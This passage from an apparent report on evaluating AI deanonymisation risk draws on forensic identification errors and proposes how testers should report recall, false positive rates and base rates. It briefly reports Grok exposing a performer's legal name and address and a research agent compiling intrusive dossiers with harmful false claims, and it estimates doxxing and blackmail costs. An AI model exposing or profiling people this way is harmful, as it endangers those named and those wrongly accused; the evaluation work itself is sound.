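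Background information discovered after a match can also make a mistake harder to correct. The FBI soon learned that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. The examiners had not known this when they identified him, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General believes it later made them less willing to reconsider. The investigation never found anything that linked him to the bombings. Someone who looks up a person named by an AI agent may also find a detail that seems incriminating, especially if the search has already selected for people with similar opinions and jobs.

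### Raymond Easton and the missing markers

In 1999, a search of Britain's DNA database matched a sample from a burglary in Bolton to Raymond Easton, who lived 175 miles away in Swindon. Bordell, in *DNA evidence doesn't give a 'yes/no answer'*, reports that Easton was 49, had Parkinson's disease and could not walk more than a few metres without help. The police charged him anyway, because the profiles agreed at all six markers the laboratory compared, and the random match probability was 1 in 37 million.

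At that rate, one or two strangers among the United Kingdom's roughly 60 million people should match along with the burglar. If every resident had been equally likely to be the burglar, the match would have meant about a 38% chance that it was Easton. His illness and the distance made the real chance far lower.

Howard's *UK DNA Mismatch* reports that the database held about 666,000 people. If the burglar was not among them, the chance of a coincidental match was about 1 in 56. If many of the profiles police search for are no rarer than this one, thousands of searches a year will regularly produce such matches.

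The laboratory then compared ten markers instead of six, and the new result excluded Easton. Howard writes that the police asked for this test after Easton provided an alibi, while a British official told the National Commission on the Future of DNA Evidence (2000) that prosecutors had thought the original figure too weak. She did not yet know whether the first match was a coincidence or a laboratory mistake, but Thompson counts it as a coincidence. Either way, the extra markers provided an independent check, and the failure was to charge Easton before using them. In Puckett's case, no DNA remained for such a test.

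Thompson describes two similar American cases. A database match implicated a Chicago woman in a burglary committed while she was in prison. In Ohio, 25-year-old Steven Myers spent seven months in jail for a burglary committed when he was 15. The victim had described a short, stout, balding man, but Myers was tall and thin. Further DNA testing eventually excluded him.

There were unusually obvious reasons to doubt the matches for Easton, the Chicago woman and Myers. An able-bodied man who lived near Bolton and had spent the evening alone might never have got a second test. The most plausible mistakes are therefore the least likely to be discovered, which makes known wrongful identifications a biased sample. Hand-checked matches in AI tests have the same bias.

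A random match probability also accounts only for coincidental matches, so it leaves out errors such as contamination. German police searched for a woman whose DNA had turned up at dozens of crime scenes, from murders to thefts. She worked for a manufacturer of the cotton swabs used to collect the samples. Her DNA was on the swabs, so repeating the test with them would have found her again.

### Robert Williams and the photo lineup

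In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search had wrongly matched a picture from the shop's security video to his driver's licence photo. The city later agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

Besides using the computer, the police had shown six photos to a security consultant for the shop, and she picked Williams. But she had seen the theft only on video, so she was repeating the computer's comparison with much the same picture.

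Even a real eyewitness adds little when police found the suspect through a face search, because any innocent person the search finds will probably look like the thief. Suppose a suspect has a 50% chance of being the thief, and a witness would pick the real thief from a lineup 70% of the time. If police had found the suspect through a stolen credit card, the witness might pick him 10% of the time when he was innocent. A pick would then have a likelihood ratio of 7 and raise the probability of guilt to 88%. If police had found him through a face search, and the witness would pick an innocent look-alike 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2 and the probability would rise to just 54%.

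The witness may feel equally sure in both cases, and a jury may be equally convinced. For this reason, the ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, argues that a lineup after a face search should not count as independently obtained evidence.

The settlement in Williams's case addresses this step. Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result or on a witness's pick from a lineup held straight after the search, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024). They also may not hold a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The ACLU of Michigan, which represented Williams, adds that the city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

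The settlement also requires examiners to tell detectives, courts and lawyers what might have made a search less reliable, as ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* explains. Such a warning is of little use unless it reaches the people who decide whether to act on the result. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says the lawsuit accused the detective of misleading a judge by leaving information out of the warrant application.

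Other police forces have since made the same mistakes. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face search and a lineup in which the victim picked him. Williams was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, according to the New York Times's *How the N.Y.P.D.'s Facial Recognition Tool Landed the Wrong Man in Jail* (2025).

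In another case, Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota. The Guardian reported in 2026 that a face search had led to her, and that her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee. A detective had compared her photos with the security footage and noted similar facial features, build and hair. Because a face search picks out people who look similar, the detective's comparison was hardly an independent check.

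MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) counted at least eight known wrongful arrests in the United States in the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI*. They also found 15 police departments that had arrested people after a face recognition match without independent evidence. The eight arrests are a minimum, since many departments do not disclose when they use the technology. We cannot calculate an error rate from these arrests because nobody has published the total number of searches or of correct arrests.

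### Measuring examiners' mistakes

Measuring an error rate requires a test with known answers. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) describes one such test, funded by the FBI. Each of 169 examiners received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers used the FBI's search system to find similar prints.

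The examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 usable comparisons of different people's prints, or about 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons where the prints did match. Five examiners made all six false identifications, while 85% of examiners missed at least one true match. No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second, independent examination would have caught all six. This is good evidence for blind verification, although the pair in Mayfield's case may have been more deceptive than any of these six.

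Koehler and Liu (2021) found much higher rates in *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches*. They analysed a compulsory test of 125 fingerprint agencies, in which the false positive rates for two pairs of very similar prints from different people were 15.9% and 28.1%. Two pairs are too few to estimate a general rate for look-alikes, and the agencies were in China, where training and procedures may differ from those in the FBI study. But the results show that an average error rate can badly mislead when a search has selected the most similar candidate.

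For example, if examiners declare a match for 60% of prints that really match, a false positive rate of 0.15% gives a declared match a likelihood ratio of 400. The false positive rates for the two look-alikes give a ratio between 2 and 4.

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that only tests like these can establish how reliable an examiner's judgement is, and that experience, confidence and professional standards are no substitute. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but said its false positive rate was substantial and probably higher than many people expected. Allowing for chance, the rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the FBI study, and 1 in 18 based on a study by police in Miami-Dade County. Most of the mistakes in the Miami study may have been clerical, and leaving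 those out lowers its figure to 1 in 73.

The National District Attorneys Association, which represents prosecutors, objected that PCAST was usurping the courts' role in deciding what evidence to admit. The FBI accused PCAST of making broad, unsupported assertions and ignoring relevant research. PCAST responded by inviting critics to submit any studies it had missed, and reported in 2017 that nothing it had seen changed its main conclusions.

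Some examiners rejected the idea of a general error rate. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI laboratory held that its method had no inherent error and that only the people applying it made mistakes. This distinction is useless to a person in Mayfield's position, because the method always requires an examiner. A better objection is that an average rate is a poor guide to the risk of error for a particular print, since some prints are much clearer than others, which is a reason to measure error rates separately for easy and difficult comparisons.

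### What to do with "inconclusive"

Fingerprint examiners can usually answer "inconclusive" as well as "match" or "no match". At the time of the Mayfield case, the FBI laboratory rarely answered "inconclusive" when the problem was the crime-scene print. An examiner who could neither identify nor exclude a suspect would usually declare the print of "no value" instead. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought that in a terrorism case, fear of letting a guilty person go could push such an examiner towards declaring a match.

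Testers who allow inconclusive answers must decide how to score them. The choice hardly affects the FBI fingerprint study, in which 455 of the 4,083 comparisons of different people's prints were inconclusive. Leaving them out raises the false positive rate only from 0.15% to 0.17%. The choice matters much more in a firearms study that PCAST reviewed, in which examiners judged whether cartridge cases came from the same gun. In 2,178 comparisons involving different guns, they gave 22 false matches, 1,421 correct exclusions and 735 inconclusive answers.

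| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 of 2,178 | 35% |

*(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science* (Dror and Scurich, 2020) criticises studies that never count an inconclusive answer as a mistake. Under that scoring, an examiner could get a perfect score by answering only the easy questions and calling the rest inconclusive. Examiners may also be more cautious when they know they are being tested, in which case their false positive rate at work would be higher than in the study.

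But 35% is not a rate of false accusation either, since an inconclusive answer does not link anyone's gun to a crime. The best solution is to publish all the counts, as in the firearms study, so that readers can calculate the rate that matters to them.

### Building these lessons into AI tests

An AI evaluation should include a separate set of look-alikes. To build it, the tester can remove the true owner from the pool and keep the wrong candidates that the system ranks highest, such as colleagues with the same job and interests. The tester should report the FPIR for these queries separately, because an overall average can hide the danger to people who resemble the person sought. If a system wrongly names somebody for 0.1% of 990 ordinary queries and 28% of ten look-alike queries, its average FPIR is only about 0.4%.

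Evaluations should also count abstentions separately for queries with and without a match. Refusals need their own count, because a model that refuses one prompt may give a name in response to another.

The person or other model that checks the names should work blind and use posts the agent did not see. The checker should be able to answer "none of them", and some sets of candidates should contain no true match, for the same reason the FBI wanted decoys.

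No result justifies calling an identification certain. Fingerprint examiners could lose their professional certification for calling a match merely "probable" until their international association dropped that rule in 2010. FBI examiners have also stopped testifying that they are "100% certain", although they still express confidence in their conclusions. AI developers can avoid claiming certainty by reporting how often the whole process, including the search tool and any human check, identifies the wrong person, and how many queries that rate is based on.

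## How many wrong identifications a misuser will accept

When few anonymous accounts have an owner that a system could find, most of the names it gives will be wrong, but it can still do harm. A stalker with one target can check a dozen leads, a harasser may not care who gets hurt, and a government can arrest everybody on a list. How much protection low precision offers depends on how much a misuser stands to lose by acting on a wrong name.

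### The price of a correct name

Someone who checks every lead will check an average of 1/precision leads for each correct identification. That is two leads at a precision of 50% and 12.5 at 8%.

Suppose somebody runs an agent on 10,000 forum accounts at $2 each, and 1% of the accounts have an owner the agent could find. The agent correctly names 67% of those owners, and it names a wrong person for 7.4% of accounts, whether or not the owner can be found. These inputs are all assumptions. The $2 is within the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, and the 67% and 7.4% come from their test on Hacker News users. The 1% base rate is a guess, and so is applying the 7.4% to accounts whose owner can't be found.

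The agent would name 67 people correctly and 740 wrongly. The search would cost $20,000, or about $300 per correct identity, and the misuser would have about 12 names to check for each correct one. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Base rate | Right names | Wrong names | Search cost per correct identity | Leads per correct identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,700 | 740 | $3 | 1.1 |
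| 10% | 670 | 740 | $30 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 67 | 740 | $300 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 740 | $3,000 | 111 |

The search cost depends on recall and the base rate but not on the false positive identification rate (FPIR). With an FPIR of 1% instead of 7.4%, a correct identity at a base rate of 1% would still cost $300 to find, but the misuser would have only 2.6 leads to check. With an FPIR of 22.5%, there would be 34. If c is the cost of searching for one account's owner and v the cost of checking one lead, then

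**cost per correct identification = c / (π × TPR) + v / precision**

Checking the 12 leads at $10 each adds $120 to the $300, assuming that a check always gives the right answer. A check that only repeats the clues from the search will confirm many wrong names, and the misuser may never find out.

### Misusers who can live with mistakes

An average over 10,000 accounts matters little to a stalker who wants to identify one person. A shortlist may be enough. In the Reddit test, a shortlist of 15 candidates included the right account for about 80% of queries with a match. A stalker who already knows the victim might recognise the right candidate. Otherwise, the stalker can look into all 15, intruding on at least 14 people who have nothing to do with the account.

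Someone who publishes names may not check any of them. *Doxxing Safety Pt I* (Barnett, 2026) defines doxxing as deliberately disclosing personal information to bully, harass or intimidate somebody, or to set off a chain of harms. A harasser who posted all 807 names from the example would expose 67 people and falsely accuse 740. The mistakes would not hinder the harasser, and a less accurate system would lead to even more victims.

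Publication is also hard to undo. CyberScoop reported that xAI's chatbot Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She said other AI tools then spread the information across the internet. A false accusation could spread just as easily.

A blackmailer can accept almost as many wrong identifications. Sending the same threat to all 807 people costs little, and those wrongly matched to an account have no secret to pay for. If one in ten of the correctly identified people paid, the blackmailer would need about $3,000 from each to cover the cost of the search.

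Other misusers have more to lose from a wrong identification. An employer who fires the wrong person for a leak may face a lawsuit and still have the leaker on the staff. Confronting the wrong employee may also alert the leaker. Low precision offers some protection against these misusers, but less as identifications become easier to check.

### Investigations at one eighteenth of the cost

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier about a person from sources anybody can query online. The agent starts with a person, not an anonymous account, so its results are not recall or precision as defined for a search. But somebody with 12 names to check needs this kind of profiling.

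The study first compared the agent with three professional investigators, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report. The comparison used 88 intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of seven consenting volunteers. After about four hours, the investigators averaged 55%, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached that score for $16, and scored 78% with a budget of $70.

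Seven volunteers are too few for a precise comparison. The investigators could use their professional tools and AI, but they had to work online, while in their normal work they can also phone or visit people. But the difference in cost is so large that it would matter even if it were half as big.

If checking a lead took as much work as answering these questions, checking the 12 leads in the forum example would cost about $3,400 with investigators and $190 with the agent. Including the $300 search, a correct and checked identity would cost about $3,700 with investigators and $490 with the agent. Poor precision is a serious obstacle when investigators check the leads, because checking then accounts for most of the cost, but it is a much smaller obstacle when agents do.

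In the second part of the study, volunteers judged dossiers about themselves. 爱范儿 reports that the agent investigated about 140 people, 89 of whom read their whole dossier and rated it. A dossier cost about $100 and averaged 12,800 words and 12 photos. The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate of how long a human would need to produce one was 30 hours. Paleka and colleagues report that the agent sometimes found evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. Twenty-seven percent of the volunteers thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

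However, 97% found at least one error. In one dossier, the agent attributed a Facebook account to the volunteer's sister when a family had made it for its cat. In another, it wrongly accused somebody of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation that the volunteer said could end a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements that the study assessed could cause serious harm.

The 97% is less bad than it sounds, because a low error rate per statement could produce it. If each dossier contained 200 independent statements, an error rate of 1.7% per statement would be enough to put at least one error in 97% of dossiers. The score of 8.2 can't replace that error rate, because it reflects an overall impression rather than the share of statements that were true. Unlike a misuser, the volunteers could also check the dossiers against what they knew about themselves. A stranger reading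 the same dossier might find the cat's account odd, but would have no reason to doubt the accusation about exaggerated achievements.

People can try to raise a misuser's costs by planting false information, but this had little effect when one volunteer tried it. The volunteer changed details such as a birth year and home town on social media and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper. The agent noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be hiding deliberately. Only the mention of the girlfriend made any difference, raising the agent's spending by just 5%. The researchers did not release the agent, and they want developers to test models for this kind of misuse before release, as developers already do for hacking.

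### SKYNET and 55 million phones

Governments can search for a type of person instead of a particular one. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, describes a program for finding couriers in Pakistan. The agency knew the phones of a few couriers and wanted to find other phones used in similar ways. It planned to scan all the phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million.

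To test one of its methods, the NSA took seven known courier phones, held each one back in turn, and trained the program to distinguish the remaining couriers from other Pakistanis. For the other Pakistanis, it used 100,000 random phones and assumed none belonged to a courier. At a setting where the program missed half the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18%.

At that rate, scanning 55 million phones would wrongly flag about 99,000 people. The test in the slides does not show how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the program would have found 500 of them, and about 0.5% of the people it flagged would have been couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) notes that the agency also gave a false positive rate of 0.008% in some cases. At that lower rate, the program would still flag 4,400 innocent people, and about 10% of the people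 it flagged would be couriers if it still found 500 of them.

The recall is even less certain than the false alarm rate because it comes from only seven phones. The program found about half of them, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from roughly 20 to 80%. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the program.

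The program apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting often took him to conflict areas. He is an example of a look-alike in selection, because a journalist who travels to the same places as couriers will have similar phone records. Collecting more of those records may only strengthen the resemblance.

The slides don't show whether anybody died because of SKYNET. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that outsiders do not know whether the agency later improved the program, abandoned it or used it. Such a list would be useful for deciding whose records an analyst should read next, because a flag would raise the odds that a phone belonged to a courier by a factor of nearly 280 (50% divided by 0.18%). But if an agency killed people on the same evidence, it would kill about 200 innocent people for every courier.

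Outsiders still know little about such uses. According to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, intelligence agencies can probably use AI to identify targets, but they work almost entirely in secret.

### Lavender's 10% error rate

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) gives the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. The +972 article says the army knew that the program made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases (quoted in Longreads, 2024). Some of the people the program marked had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

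Lavender's 10% and SKYNET's 0.18% can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The 10% appears to be the share of marked people who were wrongly marked (1 minus precision), which would be about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. If the program screened all of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, those 3,700 would be 0.17% of the people who should not have been on the list, almost the same as SKYNET's false alarm rate of 0.18%. The difference in precision would come from the base rate. About 1.5% of the people in Gaza would have been true targets by the army's definition, compared with 0.002% of the phones in Pakistan if there were 1,000 couriers.

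The 10% figure comes from unnamed officers, not a published test, and depends on whom the army counted as a militant. The Guardian also reported the story, but The Conversation notes that the Guardian article relied on the same six sources as +972, so it is not independent confirmation.

The army did not deny that Lavender existed but said its output was only advisory and humans made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign* adds that the army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes.

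Human approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer can catch mistakes. One of +972's sources said that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a target, just enough to check that it was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The Inquirer's examples of errors include a man with the same name as a Hamas member and somebody who had inherited a phone number. Checking the target's sex would not catch the first error, and would catch the second only if that person was a woman.

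The list also understates the number of people at risk. According to +972, the army usually attacked the marked men at home at night, when their families were there. If the officers' account is right, the army accepted an error rate of about one in ten for a decision it could not reverse.

### Face recognition in the street

Police in Britain use live face recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. A government might misuse the same cameras to look for dissidents, so the published police results show how well picking people out of a crowd can work. The forces also report false alerts, so this is one of the few kinds of identification with error figures from real use.

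| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London's Oxford Circus, early 2020 | 8,600 | 1 | 7 | 814 |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | Probably at least 962 | 10 | 3 |
| British Transport Police pilot, 2026 | Over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Sussex, reported in January 2026 | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0 |

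The Oxford Circus figures come from The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*. Its headline gives a "false identification rate" of 86%, meaning the share of alerts that were wrong, although seven out of eight is 87.5%. The error rate was 0.08% of the people who walked past.

By 2025, the false alert rate in London was 0.0003%, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras led to 962 arrests that year. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 99% of the alerts were correct, since the force does not arrest everyone it correctly recognises. A newer Metropolitan Police statement gives 12 false alerts in a year, again for more than three million faces, and over 2,100 arrests in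 all.

Searching a crowd can therefore be useful even when the base rate is low. In London, only about one passer-by in 3,000 led to an arrest, but the false alert rate was more than 20,000 times lower than the 7.4% assumed for the forum agent. A system with error rates this low would be far more useful to a repressive government than any language model tested so far.

The railway pilot shows what happens to the same false alert rate when the cameras see nobody on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports one false alert and no correct ones, so precision was zero. One false alert in 330,000 faces is about the same rate as in the rest of London. (With only one event, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.)

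Biometric Update reports that Sussex Police call their system "100 percent" accurate. None of its 61 alerts were false, but by the rule of three, up to about 5% of its alerts could be wrong in the long run. These counts also don't include people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert, so they can't be used to estimate recall.

Eight of London's ten false alerts involved black people. The police said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people passing the cameras were black. If a fifth were black and false alerts were equally likely for everyone, the chance of eight or more in ten involving black people would be about 1 in 13,000. If half were black, it would be about 5%.

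Even a correct alert may not justify stopping somebody. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, objects that most of the people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest. Precision measures how often alerts identified the right person, but not whether that person belonged on the list.

A false alert in the street is fairly easy to correct because the person is there and can show an identity card. When an agent links an online account to the wrong person, the account's owner is not there to correct it, and the person named may not know about the accusation.

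### Matching the measure to the misuser

No single figure describes the danger from all these people.

| Misuser | What a wrong name costs them | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stalker with one target | A short check | Chance that the right person is on a shortlist they can check |
| Blackmailer | A wasted message | Cost per correct identification |
| Harasser who publishes names | Nothing | Right and wrong names per 1,000 searches |
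| Employer looking for a leaker | A lawsuit, or a warning to the real leaker | Precision among colleagues who resemble one another |
| Government that punishes everybody on a list | Little, if nobody can appeal | Number of people wrongly listed in the whole population |
| Police who can check an identity on the spot | A few minutes and perhaps a complaint | False alerts per million people, and the share of alerts that are wrong |

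Recall and cost are more useful than precision for judging the risk from a stalker or blackmailer, while precision matters more for an employer who wants to avoid mistakes. A government that wants to frighten its critics may find wrong arrests useful, because they show people that staying silent won't protect them.

These measures mostly describe how useful a system is to the misuser. An evaluation should also separately count the people the system wrongly names, because they are harmed whether or not the misuser succeeds. In the forum example, the system wrongly names 740 people and correctly identifies 67. If being wrongly named is even a tenth as bad as being exposed, the wrong identifications do more total harm than the correct ones.

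Counting wrong identifications can change which safeguard looks best. Suppose a developer trains the agent to protect account owners, and it now identifies 34 of them instead of 67. The number of people wrongly named stays at 740 if the agent abstains on the other 33, but rises to 773 if it gives a wrong name for each of them. Recall is the same in both cases, but the second safeguard protects 33 owners by wrongly naming 33 other people.

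## How an evaluation should state its results

A tester who has counted right names, wrong names and abstentions still has to decide what to publish. AI developers usually describe their tests in a *system card*, a document they release with a new model. Many readers will remember only one number from it, so the choice of that number matters.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists a "tracking and surveillance suite" among its tests of longer conversations. The card's summary puts the suite under safeguards, so it presumably measures how the model responds to requests for help with surveillance. The summary describes Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 on safeguards overall. Readers can learn from this whether the model has become more willing to help, but not how many people it could name or how many of those names would be wrong.

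Anthropic's tests of influence operations come closer to measuring ability. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test in which a model runs a whole campaign on simulated social media, and the abilities of concern include "personalized targeting at scale". Anthropic used a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. The Claude Mythos 5.1 card also covers influence operations. But tailoring a message to a voter is a different task from finding out who wrote an anonymous post, and a model could be good at only one of them.

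None of these results shows how often a model names somebody when there is nobody to find. Paleka and colleagues, whose profiling agent outperformed professional investigators, still urge developers to test for such misuse before release, which suggests that these tests are not yet routine.

### What the standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for publishing the results of dangerous capability evaluations. A grader gives a model report one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Developers should state, for example, which threat the test concerns, how many questions it contains, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, and how uncertain the score is.

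The checklist covers only question sets about chemical and biological weapons, although McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects. The checklist has no item for the base rate, probably because every biology exam question has an answer. A developer could therefore report an identification test that meets every criterion without mentioning the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

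Official guidance is more general. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft on AI benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying a score beyond the scope of the test.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten governmental members, has also published advice for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The advice does not cover how to interpret results and leaves most questions about testing agents to other documents, but it notes that a company screening job applicants might care more about recall or more about precision, depending on its aims.

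The same document notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate *external validity*, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions. Precision measured in a closed-world test does not carry over to a population in which most queries have no match. Regulators therefore arguably already have a reason under the code to ask for the base rate, even without a rule about identification.

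### The fields of the form

The proposed statement of results starts with the task and the misuser the tester has in mind, because they determine whether a result is useful. A 15-name shortlist that includes the right person is enough for a stalker, but it is nearly useless to an employer who wants to fire one leaker. The tester should also state the scoring rules, such as whether the system may offer several names and whether a similar name counts as correct.

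The tester should also report the size of the candidate pool and how they chose it. Identifying someone among 10,000 random internet users is a very different test from identifying someone among 10,000 nurses. If the system searches the open web, the tester cannot give a pool size but can report how many candidates the system examined and rejected.

The form then gives the number of queries with and without a match, and how the tester knows which are which. The two groups should resemble each other, because a system can easily abstain on an account with five posts. There is a simple check for this. Suppose a system scores each candidate separately and names the one with the highest score if it is above the threshold. If it names a wrong person while the true owner is in the pool, it would name the same person with the owner removed, because that person would still have the highest score.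 For similar queries, the FPIR should therefore be at least as high as the wrong-match rate. If it is much lower, the unmatched queries were probably easier. (A language model that chooses from a shortlist might not follow this rule exactly.)

An evaluation should report recall, the wrong-match rate and the FPIR each with a count and an interval as well as a percentage, because an FPIR of zero could come from 50 queries or 50,000. The tester should also count people, not just texts, because the usual intervals are too narrow when one person wrote many of the queries. More elaborate methods, such as the generalised linear mixed model, can allow for such groups of related results. In its AI 800-3 guidance, NIST tried this model on data from 22 language models.

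An evaluation should report precision at several base rates, including at least one high and one very low. Any single figure rests on an unstated assumption about the population. The evaluation should also state the lowest base rate that its sample can support. Otherwise, anyone can put a tiny base rate into the formula and get a precision figure that no evidence supports.

Testers should report results separately for look-alikes and for subgroups such as people who post a lot. They should also give the number of errors for each subgroup, so that readers can see when there are too few errors to compare subgroups.

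The next entry is calibration. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that mistakes in the answer key can distort calibration results more than accuracy. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures. In an identification test, a system that confidently finds a person's second account will look overconfident if the tester did not know about that account. The form must also give the base rate at which the tester measured calibration.

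The cost entry should list the cost of searching separately from the number of leads to check, because checking a lead costs a stalker and a company very different amounts.

The tester should name the exact model, its tools, its reasoning effort, the active safeguards and the number of runs. Low recall is weak evidence that a model can't identify people if it refused half the requests. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next under identical conditions. Someone misusing the model can also repeat a search, so the tester should state whether a name had to recur across runs before it counted as an identification.

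### An invented evaluation

Suppose a tester runs a system on 2,000 anonymous accounts whose owners are in a pool of 10,000 named profiles, and on 20,000 anonymous accounts whose owners are not. The system names the right owner for 600 of the 2,000 accounts and the wrong owner for one. It also names somebody for three of the 20,000. The tester could fill in the form as follows, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets.

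| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and misuser | Find the profile behind a forum account, one name allowed; a harasser who searches many accounts and publishes the names |
| Candidate pool | 10,000 profiles, drawn at random from a professional network |
| Queries | 2,000 with a match and 20,000 without, one per person (base rate 9.1%) |
| Recall | 600 of 2,000, or 30% (28.0–32.0%) |
| Wrong-match rate | 1 of 2,000, or 0.05% (0.01–0.28%) |
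| FPIR | 3 of 20,000, or 0.015% (0.005–0.044%) |
| Abstentions | 1,399 with a match and 19,997 without; no refusals |
| Precision | 99.8% at a base rate of 50%, 95% at 1%, 17% at 0.01% |
| Lowest base rate supported | 1.5% for a precision of 90%; 0.16% for a precision of 50% |
| Look-alikes | Somebody named for 20 of 500 extra queries, or 4% (2.6–6.1%), with the owner removed and colleagues in the same job added |
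| Subgroups | Recall of 45% for 1,200 owners with at least 50 posts and 7.5% for 800 with fewer; too few false positives to compare |
| Calibration | Average stated confidence of 97%; 600 of 604 names right (99.3%) at the test's base rate |
| Search cost per correct identification | $13 at a base rate of 50%, $667 at 1%, about $67,000 at 0.01% |
| Model, tools and effort | Exact version, no web search, highest effort, one run, safeguards off |

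The precision entry needs its own table because percentages alone do not show how many people a search would affect. The next table shows what would happen if somebody searched for the owners of a million accounts.

| Base rate | Accounts with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 150,000 | 325 | 99.8% | 98.8% to over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 154 | 95% | 86–98% |
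| 0.01% | 100 | 30 | 150 | 17% | 6–39% |

The tester calculates the last column twice, first with all three rates at the unfavourable ends of their intervals and then with all three at the favourable ends. The resulting range is cautious, because all three rates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

The three false positives hardly affect the first row, but they make five out of six names wrong in the last. A mistake in the answer key would also have a large effect on the last row. If one of the three accounts actually belonged to the person the system named, the FPIR would fall to 0.01% and precision in that row would rise from 17% to about 23%, before counting the extra correct match. The tester should therefore check each false positive by hand, which takes little time when there are only three.

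To find the lowest base rate that the sample supports, the tester chooses a precision P and solves the precision formula for π, again using the unfavourable ends of the intervals:

**π/(1 − π) = highest FPIR / (lowest recall × (1 − P)/P − highest wrong-match rate)**

For a precision of 90%, this gives a base-rate limit of 1.5%. At a base rate of 1%, the tester can publish 95% as the best estimate but should not promise that at least 90% of the names would be right. For a precision of 50%, the limit is 0.16%, or about one account in 630. The last row of the table is far below both limits, so the tester should include it on the form only with its range. Even with no false positives in 20,000 unmatched queries, the limit for 50% precision would still have been about 0.07%.

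The look-alike result implies that an employer could get many more wrong names than the ordinary FPIR suggests. If one account in ten has a match, about 99% of the names would be right at the ordinary FPIR. That would fall to about 45% if the other people in the pool were all colleagues like those in the look-alike test and recall stayed the same.

### Rewriting a headline

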